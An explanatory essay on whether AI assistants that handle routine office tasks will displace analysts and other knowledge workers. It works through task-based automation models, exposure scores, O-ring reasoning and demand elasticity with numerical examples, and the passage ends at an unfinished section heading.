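# Whether AI that handles only routine office tasks will displace workers in complex knowledge work

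## Routine tasks, complex jobs and displacement

Office workers use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft email, schedule meetings and summarise documents. Economists disagree about how this will affect complex knowledge work, which includes jobs such as analysis, legal advice, engineering and management. The value of these jobs lies mainly in solving problems and making decisions that take specialised knowledge and training. Suppose a company has 20 analysts who each work 40 hours a week, and an AI assistant saves each of them two hours a week of email and scheduling. Will the company eventually employ fewer analysts?

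AI that handles only routine office tasks could still displace analysts, even if it takes over only their correspondence and leaves the analysis to them. Saving 20 analysts two hours each a week frees 40 hours, which is one analyst's working week. The assumption that AI handles only routine tasks may also be out of date, if AI can now do more than email and scheduling.

The example assumes assistant-level AI, meaning a language model that helps with routine office tasks one at a time while a person directs and checks its work. For instance, an analyst asks it to draft a reply moving a client call to Thursday, reads the draft, changes a line and sends it. An agent, by contrast, is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task by itself. An agent asked for the monthly sales report queries the company's database, finds the regions that missed their targets, draws the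 charts, writes the commentary and delivers the file.

By late 2026 the strongest models do more than routine tasks. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, describe a move from single replies to longer work as agents. They cite measurements in which the length of task that models complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024. It is therefore easy to confuse two questions about the team of analysts: how their number would change if AI did only the email and scheduling, and whether AI does only that. Someone can accept that AI limited to those tasks would not reduce the number of analysts, and still expect fewer analysts because AI is no longer limited to them.

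### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economists who study automation start by dividing jobs into tasks. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) considered tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which a computer could do. On this view, an occupation is a set of tasks, all of which the worker must do. An analyst, for example, answers email and books meetings, but also cleans data, builds forecasts, judges which results matter and explains them to managers.

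Autor and his co-authors call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the procedure well enough to code it. Whether a task is routine doesn't depend on how difficult people find it. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read scrawled handwriting on a cheque, but in 2003 no programmer could state the rules for either task, so both were non-routine. A bookkeeper's calculations take training and concentration, but the rules specify them completely, and computers took over this work decades ago.

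The paper puts the relation between the two kinds of work into a small model:

Q = (R + C)^(1−b) × N^b

Here Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour and b is a number between 0 and 1. Computers can replace routine labour unit for unit because R and C are added together. The result is multiplied by N, so cheap and plentiful routine work makes an extra hour of non-routine work more productive. As long as the two kinds of work are imperfect substitutes, a fall in the price of routine work does not remove the demand for non-routine work. Cash machines, for example, took over much of what bank tellers did but could not verify a signature. American data from 1960 to 1998 fit the model fairly well. From the 1970s workers did less routine work and more analysis and communication, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest.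 The model accounts for 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates after 1970. Almost half of the shift it explains came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

Language models can do some tasks that are non-routine under the 2003 definition. Nobody ever wrote down the rules for a tactful reply to an annoyed client, for example, but a language model can draft one because it has learned patterns from a vast body of text. In the debate over office assistants, "routine task" therefore means, more loosely, a task that follows a known procedure and needs little specialised knowledge in the job concerned. Its opposite is an expert task, which involves solving problems or making decisions and does need such knowledge.

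A more careful replacement comes from del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research on AI and employment. They ask four yes-or-no questions about a task. Does it need domain expertise beyond the first few years of study or professional experience? Is the goal ambiguous, or success a matter of judgement? Does it have parts that depend on each other, so that one failure ruins the whole? Does it need a lot of context, such as many data sources or specialised tools? A task with at least three yeses is complex, and anything less is simple. These are some of their scores:

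| Task | Expertise | Unclear goal | Dependent parts | Much context | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, documents, meetings | no | no | no | no | 0, simple |
| Customer support by live chat | no | no | no | yes | 1, simple |
| Drafting contracts, complaints and memos | yes | no | no | yes | 2, simple |
| Consulting on new products and strategy | yes | yes | yes | no | 3, complex |
| Business strategy for small firms | no | yes | yes | yes | 3, complex |

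Email and scheduling are among the simplest tasks on this scale, which fits the example of the 20 analysts. But the cut-off at three is a choice, and a task it classes as simple can still require expertise. Drafting contracts counts as simple, for example, although a person without legal training could hardly check the result. Each score also applies to a task as a particular experiment set it, so programming or writing can fall on either side of the cut-off. Over 70 per cent of the experiments in the review dealt with simple tasks, so most experimental findings about AI at work concern the easier end of professional jobs.

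### What displacement means

When people say that AI takes jobs, they may mean any of four things. If the assistant books meetings that the analysts used to book, the company has automated a task. If the analysts then spend their two hours on forecasts or on checking the assistant's drafts, their job has changed. If one of the 20 analysts later leaves for another employer and the manager decides that 19 can cope, the number of jobs has fallen without a dismissal. If the manager instead dismisses one of them, that is a layoff. Displacement is a fall in the number of people working in an occupation because machines do part of the work, and it includes both the unfilled post and the layoff. Automating a task or changing a job is not displacement, though either may lead to it.

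How far automating routine tasks leads to displacement depends partly on the job. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, describes a project manager who hands over time sheets, logistics and some of the slides to AI. If the manager uses the time to come up with better ideas, he or she becomes more valuable to the firm. If the job had consisted of only two tasks and AI did both, the job would disappear. Between these extremes, much depends on whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper. According to the newsletter, a long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly one task, is likely to be at greater risk from automation than a management consultant with seven or eight tasks, even though the consultant's work overlaps more with what AI can do today.

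How a firm sheds jobs also determines who bears the loss. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish hiring freezes, unfilled departures and layoffs. A hiring freeze keeps out young applicants without increasing departures, leaving posts empty shrinks a group gradually, and layoffs hurt people who already have the job. All three may leave a firm with the same number of employees at the end of the year, so a study of layoffs alone can miss displacement altogether.

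Many published findings concern relative employment decline, which means that one group's employment fell compared with that of a similar group. Suppose the number of analysts under 26 in a country grows by 2 per cent while the number of older analysts grows by 10 per cent. Employment of young analysts has then fallen by about 7 per cent relative to that of older analysts, even though there are more young analysts than before.

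### How researchers score exposure

Researchers looking for displacement across an economy use exposure scores to identify which occupations AI could affect. These scores estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for.

The standard score of the first kind comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper written largely at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It uses O*NET, a US government database that lists more than 19,000 tasks across occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. A task counts fully if a chatbot alone could save that much time, half if it would take additional software built around the model, and not at all otherwise. Suppose an analyst's job had ten equally important tasks, and a chatbot could speed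 up two of them alone and another four with additional software. The job's score would be 40 per cent. It would be 20 per cent if the software-dependent tasks were left out, and 60 per cent if they were counted in full.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half. They state that exposure does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, so these figures are not forecasts of job loss. An analyst with a score of 40 per cent might end up with a better job or with none.

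The ratings were also made in early 2023 and are now out of date. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) reports that newer systems can browse and operate software directly, so some tasks that once needed additional tools are now fully exposed. It also rates more tasks as not exposed, because its raters had to consider physical and in-person requirements. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, re-rated the O*NET tasks for the agents of 2026 and found that the results depend heavily on the half credit for software-dependent tasks. Their main index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do if it includes that credit, and more if it doesn't. They regard the size of the credit as a choice that data cannot settle.

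The other kind of score is based on what people do with AI. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes Claude, matched records of Claude's use to the O*NET list. A task counts if it is feasible under the 2023 ratings and Claude's users do it often enough for work. They gave full weight to use that automates a task and half to use that assists a person, then averaged the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time each takes. The resulting scores are far lower than the feasibility ratings. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of the tasks, but Claude covered 33 per cent. Authorising drug refills has the highest feasibility rating, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

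An exposure score built from usage data depends on who uses the product. Computing and mathematical occupations hold 3.4 per cent of American jobs but generate 32 per cent of conversations with the consumer version of Claude, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026). Yin and Ogut estimated the relation between exposure and employment ten times, changing only the platform data behind the score. The size of the estimate varied by a factor of 1.9, and its sign differed between Claude's consumer and enterprise users. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage records are better evidence of how AI helps its users than of whom it has replaced. This is a serious limitation for any study of displacement, because an analyst who has lost the job no longer appears in the records as an analyst.

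### Comparing jobs before and after ChatGPT

Once researchers have exposure scores, they usually compare highly exposed occupations with less exposed ones, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If unemployment rises from 3 to 4 per cent in the exposed occupations and from 5 to 5.5 per cent in the others, it has risen half a percentage point more in the exposed group, and researchers attribute that difference to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession. But it assumes that the gap between the groups would have stayed the same without AI.

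There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. According to Anthropic, just before ChatGPT appeared, the quarter of workers most exposed to AI earned 47 per cent more on average than workers with no exposure, and 17.4 per cent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 per cent of the unexposed workers. A pandemic or a rise in interest rates affects such different groups differently. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the less exposed workers, who more often had to work in person.

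The main weakness of these comparisons is that the two groups may already have been diverging, and Frank and colleagues find that they were. They used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad occupation. In exposed occupations, the risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and levelled off afterwards. The change followed the US central bank's interest rate. In a statistical model that left out interest rates, exposure appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT, but that effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

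They call the launch a faulty natural experiment because no single date separates the periods before and after AI. Models were improving both before and after November 2022, and employers may hire according to what they expect AI to do next year. However, their result does not rule out displacement. Unemployment insurance records cover people who have lost a job and can claim benefits, so they can miss graduates whom employers never hired.

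## The case that AI assistants leave complex jobs in place

The argument that the company will go on employing 20 analysts does not start from employment data. It starts from how analysts spend their time:

1. AI assistants speed up routine tasks, such as drafting email, and leave expert tasks to people.
2. Most of what a complex job is worth to an employer comes from its expert tasks.
3. Professionals who spend less time on routine tasks spend more of it on expert tasks, which improves their work.

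Conclusion: employers will still need about as many professionals, although the content of their jobs will change.

### Newport, Gans and Berger on professional work

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about office work, argued in *Do We Need AI to Revolutionize Work?* (2024) that language models on their own would not transform knowledge work. They can draft an email, tidy up a hurried one or summarise a long chat, which Newport called "useful, but not necessarily transformative". Personal computers also sped up administrative tasks, but office workers ended up with more of those tasks to do.

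*On Bottlenecks and Productivity* (2026) bases its explanation on the work of Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist turned management thinker who argued in the 1980s that the slowest step limits the output of a whole production line. If a workshop makes chicken coops and the roof takes longest, building the frames faster only leaves more unfinished coops waiting for roofs. An analyst's slowest step is usually working out what the figures mean, and an assistant that answers clients faster does not speed that up.

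Newport's view of where the saved time goes is less hopeful than the third premise. In *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?* (2026), he fears that AI is bringing more messages and rough drafts, but not more concentrated work. If he is right, the two hours each analyst saves fill up with other small tasks, and the company keeps 20 analysts because none has time to spare. If the analysts spend the hours on forecasts instead, the company keeps them because their work has improved. Their jobs are less secure if the time goes on email, because the company then gains nothing from the assistant, and a manager who stopped the extra messages could do without one analyst.

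In 2024, Newport made exceptions to his argument for computer code, custom images and some customer support, where he thought language models could disrupt whole fields at once. He also expected a much larger effect from AI that could plan, in which he included predicting what will happen and what other people are thinking. Such a system would answer an email by itself, and he proposed emptying an inbox as the test. That describes an agent, so his 2024 argument applies only to assistant-level AI.

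In *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* (June 2026), Newport still saw no sign of AI hollowing out the workforce, but his reasoning had changed. He had interviewed several small-business owners who used AI to write rough software tools for their own operations. This reminded him of a high school summer job in which he programmed time-sheet and inventory applications for a consulting firm and put no consultants out of work. Two years earlier, he had treated writing code as an exception, so his newer argument doesn't depend on AI being limited to email and scheduling. However, it rests on a handful of interviews with small firms, which employ few analysts or lawyers.

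*The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, focuses on the work that people keep. It begins with a remark that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made in May 2026: if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents. The lawyer has more time to understand what the client wants and to test a strategy, the service gets better and cheaper, and more people may buy it. But Gans also describes the opposite outcome, in which lawyers have less work to do and firms need fewer of them.

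Which outcome is more likely depends heavily on how much of the job AI takes over. If AI does 90 per cent of a lawyer's work, the lawyer has ten times as many hours for the rest, and the firm has to find a use for them. If it saves an analyst two hours in a 40-hour week, the analyst has 40 hours for other work instead of 38, about 5 per cent more, and most companies could probably use that much more analysis. The argument is therefore much more convincing for an assistant that handles only email and scheduling than for the AI in Amodei's remark.

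Guy Berger, who writes a newsletter on the labour market, reaches a similar conclusion about AI in general. "More disruption will happen within roles than across them," he predicts in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. He expects the change to take years and probably decades, with sudden shifts in particular roles, and thinks that AI's average effect on the labour market has been very small so far. He expects some workers to earn less or have to make costly moves to other work, and thinks AI probably already contributes to the higher unemployment of young graduates. Berger offers his prediction as a judgement, without a model or data behind it, and advises readers not to trust confident predictions, including his own.

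### Acemoglu's estimate of the economic gains

If AI affects few tasks and saves little on each, employers have little labour to do without. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu put numbers on this for the whole economy in a paper that first circulated in 2024, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result that lets economists add up small savings on individual tasks:

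productivity gain = share of the economy's output that comes from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The same multiplication works for a single job. If email and scheduling take five hours of an analyst's 40-hour week, or 12.5 per cent, and the assistant cuts that time by 40 per cent, the analyst saves 12.5 per cent × 40 per cent = 5 per cent of the week, or two hours.

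In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Maxwell Tabarrok goes through the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu concluded from the 2023 exposure ratings by Eloundou and her colleagues that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks. Another study suggested that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those, which leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy's output. In early experiments AI had raised workers' productivity by about 30 per cent, and labour makes up about half of costs, so the average cost saving was about 15 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15 per cent gives a saving of roughly 0.7 per cent across the economy. Acemoglu's unrounded figure was at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.06 per cent a year.

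Acemoglu thought that even this estimate might be too high, because the experiments mostly tested easy-to-learn tasks, which have a clear measure of success that a model can learn from. He expected AI to save less on tasks that depend heavily on context and have no such measure. Moving a client call to Thursday is easy to learn, while deciding which sales region deserves more money is hard. If Acemoglu is right, AI saves least on the tasks that make professional jobs valuable.

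Acemoglu's estimate is of output, not jobs, so a gain of 0.66 per cent across the economy could coincide with the loss of most jobs in one small occupation. The economics newsletter Noahpinion, in *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* (2024), quotes a press interview in which Acemoglu forecast that AI would take over, or at least heavily aid, 5 per cent of jobs within a decade. That is not a forecast of displacement either, since a worker whom AI heavily aids may well keep the job.

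Critics objected that Acemoglu had set aside parts of his model. The paper lists four ways in which AI can raise productivity: it can take over tasks from people, help people with the tasks they keep, make machines better at tasks they already do, and create new tasks for people. The estimate counts only the first two. Tabarrok found one sentence of justification for leaving out improvements to existing machines. He also complained that Acemoglu discussed mainly harmful new tasks, such as producing misinformation, and gave no evidence that they would outnumber useful ones. Acemoglu also dismissed faster scientific research as unlikely to matter within ten years.

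Noahpinion agrees with Tabarrok and gives a historical reason to think new tasks matter. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of their mechanical power. Owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor and changed nothing else saved little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers rearranged their factories around many small motors. The new layout also created work for people who operated and maintained machine tools. By this comparison, an assistant that drafts email in an otherwise unchanged office resembles the swapped engine, and early measurements of it may be a poor guide to its later effects.

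These omissions probably make Acemoglu's productivity forecast too low, but they don't weaken the case that professionals will keep their jobs. Improving tasks that machines already do takes no work from anyone, and new tasks would add work. Tabarrok's complaint about the age of the evidence is more damaging. Acemoglu took results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023, and assumed that they would hold for ten years. Tabarrok doubts that many exposure estimates from 2018 would have included graphic design or creative writing, which ranked near the top a few years later. If firms could profitably automate all the exposed tasks instead of 23 per cent, the same multiplication would give a gain of 3 per cent, more than four times as much, even if the saving per task stayed the same.

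The economic gains from AI may be limited, however good it becomes at a few tasks. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides, presents a calculation by the economists Jones and Tonetti in which AI becomes infinitely productive at writing software, which makes up about 2 per cent of GDP. GDP rises by only about 2 per cent, because software cannot easily substitute for other work and the tasks that AI does not do limit total output. The limit is low only because software is a small part of the economy, and it would be much higher for AI that could do most office work.

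### How faster email could make analysis more valuable

In Acemoglu's calculation, saving time on email has no effect on the value of a forecast. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) assumes instead that the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. A sales forecast based on the wrong data is useless, for example, however clearly the analyst explains it. The paper builds on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

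The newsletter aleximas sets out the model step by step. A job has n tasks, and the worker has h hours to divide among them. The quality of each task is a × the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. Since the tasks are equally important, the worker does best to spend h/n hours on each:

output = (a × h/n)^n

The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, θ (theta). If machines do k of the tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among the n − k tasks that remain:

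output = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

When AI takes over routine tasks, workers spend more time on each remaining task and do it better, which raises the value of all the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose an analyst has four tasks: answering email, cleaning data, making forecasts and explaining the results. The quality of each task equals the share of the week the analyst spends on it, so dividing the week evenly gives each a quality of 0.25. The table shows what happens as a machine takes over the tasks one by one.

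| Tasks done by machine | Analyst's time on each remaining task | Output | Output if θ = 0.25 | This step raises output if θ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | (1/4)^4 = 0.0039 | 0.0039 | – |
| 1 | 1/3 | θ × (1/3)^3 = 0.037θ | 0.0093 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 1/2 | θ^2 × (1/2)^2 = 0.25θ^2 | 0.0156 | 0.148 |
| 3 | all of it | θ^3 | 0.0156 | 0.25 |
| 4 | none | θ^4 | 0.0039 | 1 |

If the machine handles email as well as the analyst did, output rises to about 2.4 times its former level, because the analyst has a third more time for each of the other three tasks and (4/3)^3 is about 2.37. Handing over email raises output even if the machine does it much worse than the analyst, whose email had a quality of 0.25, as long as the machine's quality θ exceeds about 0.105. In practice the threshold would be higher, because the firm has to pay for the machine.

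Each task a machine takes over leaves people more time for the rest, so they do those tasks better and become harder to replace. To raise output by taking over the last task, the machine would have to do it better than an analyst who spends the whole week on it. This is the optimistic reading of Amodei's last 10 per cent. But as aleximas points out, a firm has the strongest incentive to automate the last task, because only then can it save the worker's whole wage. It might do so even if the machine's work were worse.

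Firms may also automate several tasks at once, even if the technology improves gradually. Suppose θ is 0.25 and the machine costs 0.0056 units of output for each task it does. Handing over email alone raises output by 0.0054, which is less than the cost. Handing over both email and data cleaning raises output by 0.0117, which exceeds the combined cost of 0.0112. A company could therefore ignore an assistant for years and then quickly reorganise a job around it.

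The example assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, which is generous, because a forecast does not become twice as good when the analyst spends twice as long on it. If quality rose only with the square root of time, handing over email would raise output only if the machine were at least about 65 per cent as good as the analyst, instead of 42 per cent. If extra time made no difference, the machine would have to be better than the analyst. The economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell raise a related doubt in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*. Benzell remarks that if height suddenly stopped mattering in basketball, tall players could not exchange their height for agility. Likewise, an analyst who is good with clients and poor at statistics may not produce better forecasts with an extra two hours.

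Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. In the example, an assistant that can do email, one of the analyst's four tasks, makes the analyst more productive by freeing time for the other three. The job's exposure score is 25 per cent, which a reader may wrongly take to mean that the job has lost a quarter of its value. Gans and Goldfarb recommend identifying a job's bottlenecks, the tasks that limit the quality of the result, and asking how automation changes the time workers can give them.

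Autor adds in his slides that jobs with similar exposure can lose very different kinds of work. Ride-hailing drivers stayed in work after technology removed the need for their expertise, while accountants lost supporting tasks and kept the expert ones. An analyst with an email assistant is in the accountant's position. An analyst whose software also makes the forecasts may be closer to the driver, still employed but with skills that more people can offer.

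### Output per worker and the number of workers

In the O-ring model, workers can earn more after partial automation because the tasks they still do become more valuable. The model does not determine how many workers a firm will employ. In an example from aleximas, ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten and customers still want only ten a day, the firm needs one worker. If the lower price leads customers to buy more than a hundred a day, the firm needs more than ten workers.

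An analyst's extra output may be better reports, which makes the number of jobs harder to predict. If the assistant's emails are as good as the analyst's were, the two saved hours give each of the other three tasks about 5 per cent more time. Under the example's generous assumption about time, those improvements would multiply to raise the analyst's output by about 17 per cent. The company benefits only if somebody uses the better reports. If managers were content with the old reports, 19 analysts could produce them.

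Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans takes this point from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the more expert or the less expert part of a job. An accounting clerk who no longer does routine bookkeeping spends more time on exceptions and clients. Fewer people can do that job, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software removes the hardest part of a job, more people can do it, so employment may rise while wages fall. An assistant that handles analysts' email removes the less expert part of their job, so higher pay for analysts would not show that companies employ as many of them as before.

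Fradkin and Benzell think that O-ring reasoning explains individual workers better than whole economies. Weighing it against models in which machines substitute for labour, they suggest giving it about 80 per cent of the weight for an individual and 20 to 30 per cent for the economy. These are guesses from a podcast, but the reasoning behind them is sound. An individual cannot easily get rid of a weak point, whereas a firm can divide a job differently and give the weak part to somebody else. They also note that workers may take the time they save as leisure, and then the quality of the remaining work does not rise.

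They mention a drawback of automation that is missing from the model: people learn from doing all the parts of a job. For instance, it is hard to edit a transcript well without having taken part in the conversation. Autor raises the same concern about routine work in general, asking whether people can acquire judgement without first doing the tedious tasks. The question matters most for junior analysts, who may do more of the routine work and have not yet learned the rest.

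The argument that AI assistants leave complex jobs in place therefore depends on four conditions:

1. Language models do not do the expert part of the job.
2. The routine part stays in the same job as the expert part.
3. Professionals turn the time they save into output that someone will pay for.
4. Firms do not hire junior professionals mainly for the routine part.

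## The case that saved time alone reduces headcount

An employer can need fewer analysts even if AI automates only part of their job. If an AI assistant saves each of 20 analysts two hours a week, 19 of them can do the team's old work. The analysts still do all the expert tasks, such as forecasting, perhaps better than before, but the company needs one fewer analyst unless it wants more analysis.

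The value of expert tasks explains why a company needs analysts, but it doesn't determine how many. That depends on how much analysis the company wants and how many hours the analysis takes. An AI assistant reduces the hours, so the number of analysts falls unless the company wants enough extra analysis to make up the difference.

### From saved hours to jobs

In *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand* (2018), the economist James Bessen of Boston University models employment in an industry as the quantity customers buy divided by the output of each worker. Adapting his model gives the extra demand needed to keep all 20 analysts employed.

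Suppose the analysts work for a consultancy that sells reports. Their pay stays the same, labour is the only cost, and competition forces the firm to lower its price whenever its costs fall. How customers respond depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε (epsilon), which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. The calculation treats ε as constant. If AI saves a share s of working time:

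- each report takes (1 − s) times as many hours as before;
- the cost of a report, and therefore its price, falls to (1 − s) times its old level;
- customers buy (1 − s)^(−ε) times as many reports.

Employment is the number of reports multiplied by the hours each one takes:

new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − s)^(−ε) × (1 − s) = (1 − s)^(1 − ε)

For a team of 20, this gives:

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Jobs if AI saves 5% of time | Jobs if AI saves 25% of time |
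|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 20.5 | 23.1 |

At an elasticity of 0, customers buy the same number of reports whatever the price. This is full conversion, the extreme case in which every hour that AI saves removes an hour of paid work. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total as before, which pays for the same 20 salaries. Above 1, they spend more, and the firm hires.

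Better AI saves more time, which makes the change in the number of jobs larger, but only the elasticity determines whether that number rises or falls. If email and scheduling take up 12.5 per cent of the analysts' week, an assistant that did all of it would eliminate at most 2.5 of the 20 jobs. Saving 25 per cent of their time would require AI that does other work too.

Most analysts work inside a company and don't sell their reports, but the same reasoning applies. If the finance director gives the department a fixed budget and each report becomes cheaper, the same 20 people produce more reports, as with an elasticity of 1. If the director wants a fixed list of reports, the department needs fewer people, as with an elasticity of 0.

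### When labour is only part of the cost

The calculation so far is generous to the analysts, because firms also pay for offices, data and software. If labour makes up half of the cost, saving 5 per cent of the labour lowers the price by only 2.5 per cent. The firm still needs 5 per cent fewer hours for each report, so customers have to respond about twice as strongly to keep everyone employed. If c is labour's share of the cost, the formula becomes:

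new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − s) × (1 − c × s)^(−ε)

When labour makes up half of costs (c = 0.5), keeping the number of jobs steady requires a demand elasticity of about 2.03 if AI saves 5 per cent of working time, and about 2.15 if it saves 25 per cent. With a 5 per cent saving, an elasticity of 1.5 reduces the team from 20 jobs to 19.7, whereas it added half a job when labour was the only cost.

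The firm must also pay for the AI, so it can cut its price by even less. If it faces little competition, it may keep the whole saving as profit. Customers then have no reason to buy more, and 19 analysts are enough even if demand is elastic. Keeping the saving is harder for a firm that bills by the hour, because it passes the saving on to clients unless it raises its rates. In a business that charges for time, higher productivity reduces the revenue from each piece of work, according to *Exploring the Impact of AI on the Economics of Big Law* (2024), an industry report on large law firms.

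Bessen notes that technology can increase demand by improving quality or speeding up delivery, as well as by lowering prices. If analysts use the two hours they save to make better forecasts, as in the O-ring model, customers might buy more reports even at the old price.

### Which professional work has elastic demand

Bessen estimated how demand for three products changed over more than a century of automation:

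| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the 19th century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose almost 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills hired more people. Later, the same kind of progress eliminated jobs. The American broadwoven textile industry had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes some of this loss to foreign trade, but he attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

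He explains the change by what people used the cloth for. In *Automation and jobs*, a shorter account of this research, he writes that the average adult in the early 19th century owned one set of clothes. Cheaper cloth therefore found many new buyers and uses. By the middle of the 20th century most people had full wardrobes, and further price cuts increased sales only slightly. Similarly, whether cheaper professional work creates jobs depends on how much useful work customers now go without because of its price.

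Demand for statutory audits probably has little room to grow. The law requires a company to have its accounts audited once a year, and the company won't buy a second audit just because the price has halved. The same is true of much internal reporting, such as a monthly sales report that managers already receive. A cheaper audit might be more thorough, but only if the client or the regulator asks for that.

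Demand for legal work seems inelastic on average, although the published evidence is thin. Terms.Law's *The Question Every Lawyer Should Be Asking* gives an elasticity of about 0.4 and cites a 1975 paper. If that figure still held and labour were the only cost, a 5 per cent time saving would reduce a firm of 20 lawyers to 19.4, and a 25 per cent saving would reduce it to 16.8. Terms.Law puts the elasticity at 0.2 to 0.4 for serious criminal defence and major mergers, where clients can hardly manage without a lawyer, and at 0.5 to 0.9 for contracts between medium-sized companies. The industry report on large law firms also describes their clients as insensitive to price.

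An average based on past purchases may miss people who have never been able to afford a lawyer. The economist Torsten Slok expects AI to create more lawyers and accountants, as Angelo (2026) reports in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*. The paradox in the title is named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Greater efficiency leads to more jobs only under certain conditions. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), demand for an occupation grows if customers respond strongly to its price and technology is a poor substitute for its workers. An email assistant meets the second condition because it cannot do a lawyer's other work, but that doesn't make clients buy more legal advice.

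Demand for software and analysis is probably more elastic. Many companies would commission more software if it cost less, and a manager who has seen one useful analysis often asks for another. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the US Department of Health and Human Services, who built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices "needed more economists rather than fewer" because faster research increased demand for it. This is direct evidence that demand for analysis is not fixed, but it comes from two offices and from the person who built the tools. An office that becomes faster may also attract work that other offices used to do, so its growth does not show that the occupation is growing.

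Elastic demand may not protect jobs if AI removes the easier part of the work. *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), assumes that demand for every occupation is elastic, but employment in its model can still fall while wages rise. This happens when fewer people can do the work that remains, as with the accounting clerk. The number of American proofreaders, for example, fell by more than 40 per cent between 2000 and 2018, although their relative wages had risen since 1980. The effect is likely to be small for analysts with an email assistant, because they all had to be able to make forecasts already, so losing the email hardly changes who qualifies.

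### The lump-of-labour objection

Economists often accuse people who predict job losses of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes this objection in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, arguing that when a powerful input gets cheaper, new products become viable and demand grows. The firm invests in AI companies and profits if people accept AI, but the history of automation supports its point about the economy as a whole. Textile mills shed most of their workers without causing permanent mass unemployment.

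The objection does not rule out job losses in one occupation. The case for fewer analysts assumes only that companies want a limited amount of analysis, even if the total amount of work in the economy can grow without limit. As Albrecht points out in *You are not a horse*, a dollar that a firm saves must go somewhere. If a company saves money on audits and spends it on advertising, employment falls in auditing and rises in advertising. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the same process among households. As people become richer, they may not want more fridges, but they are likely to want more health care, so total employment can rise while some industries lose jobs.

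New jobs elsewhere may not help the analyst who lost one. Bessen expects automation to move many jobs between industries, and warns that workers may need to learn new skills or move to another region. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation can at first reduce demand for labour in the affected tasks, and that higher productivity may create other jobs only later.

### Turning two hours each into one job

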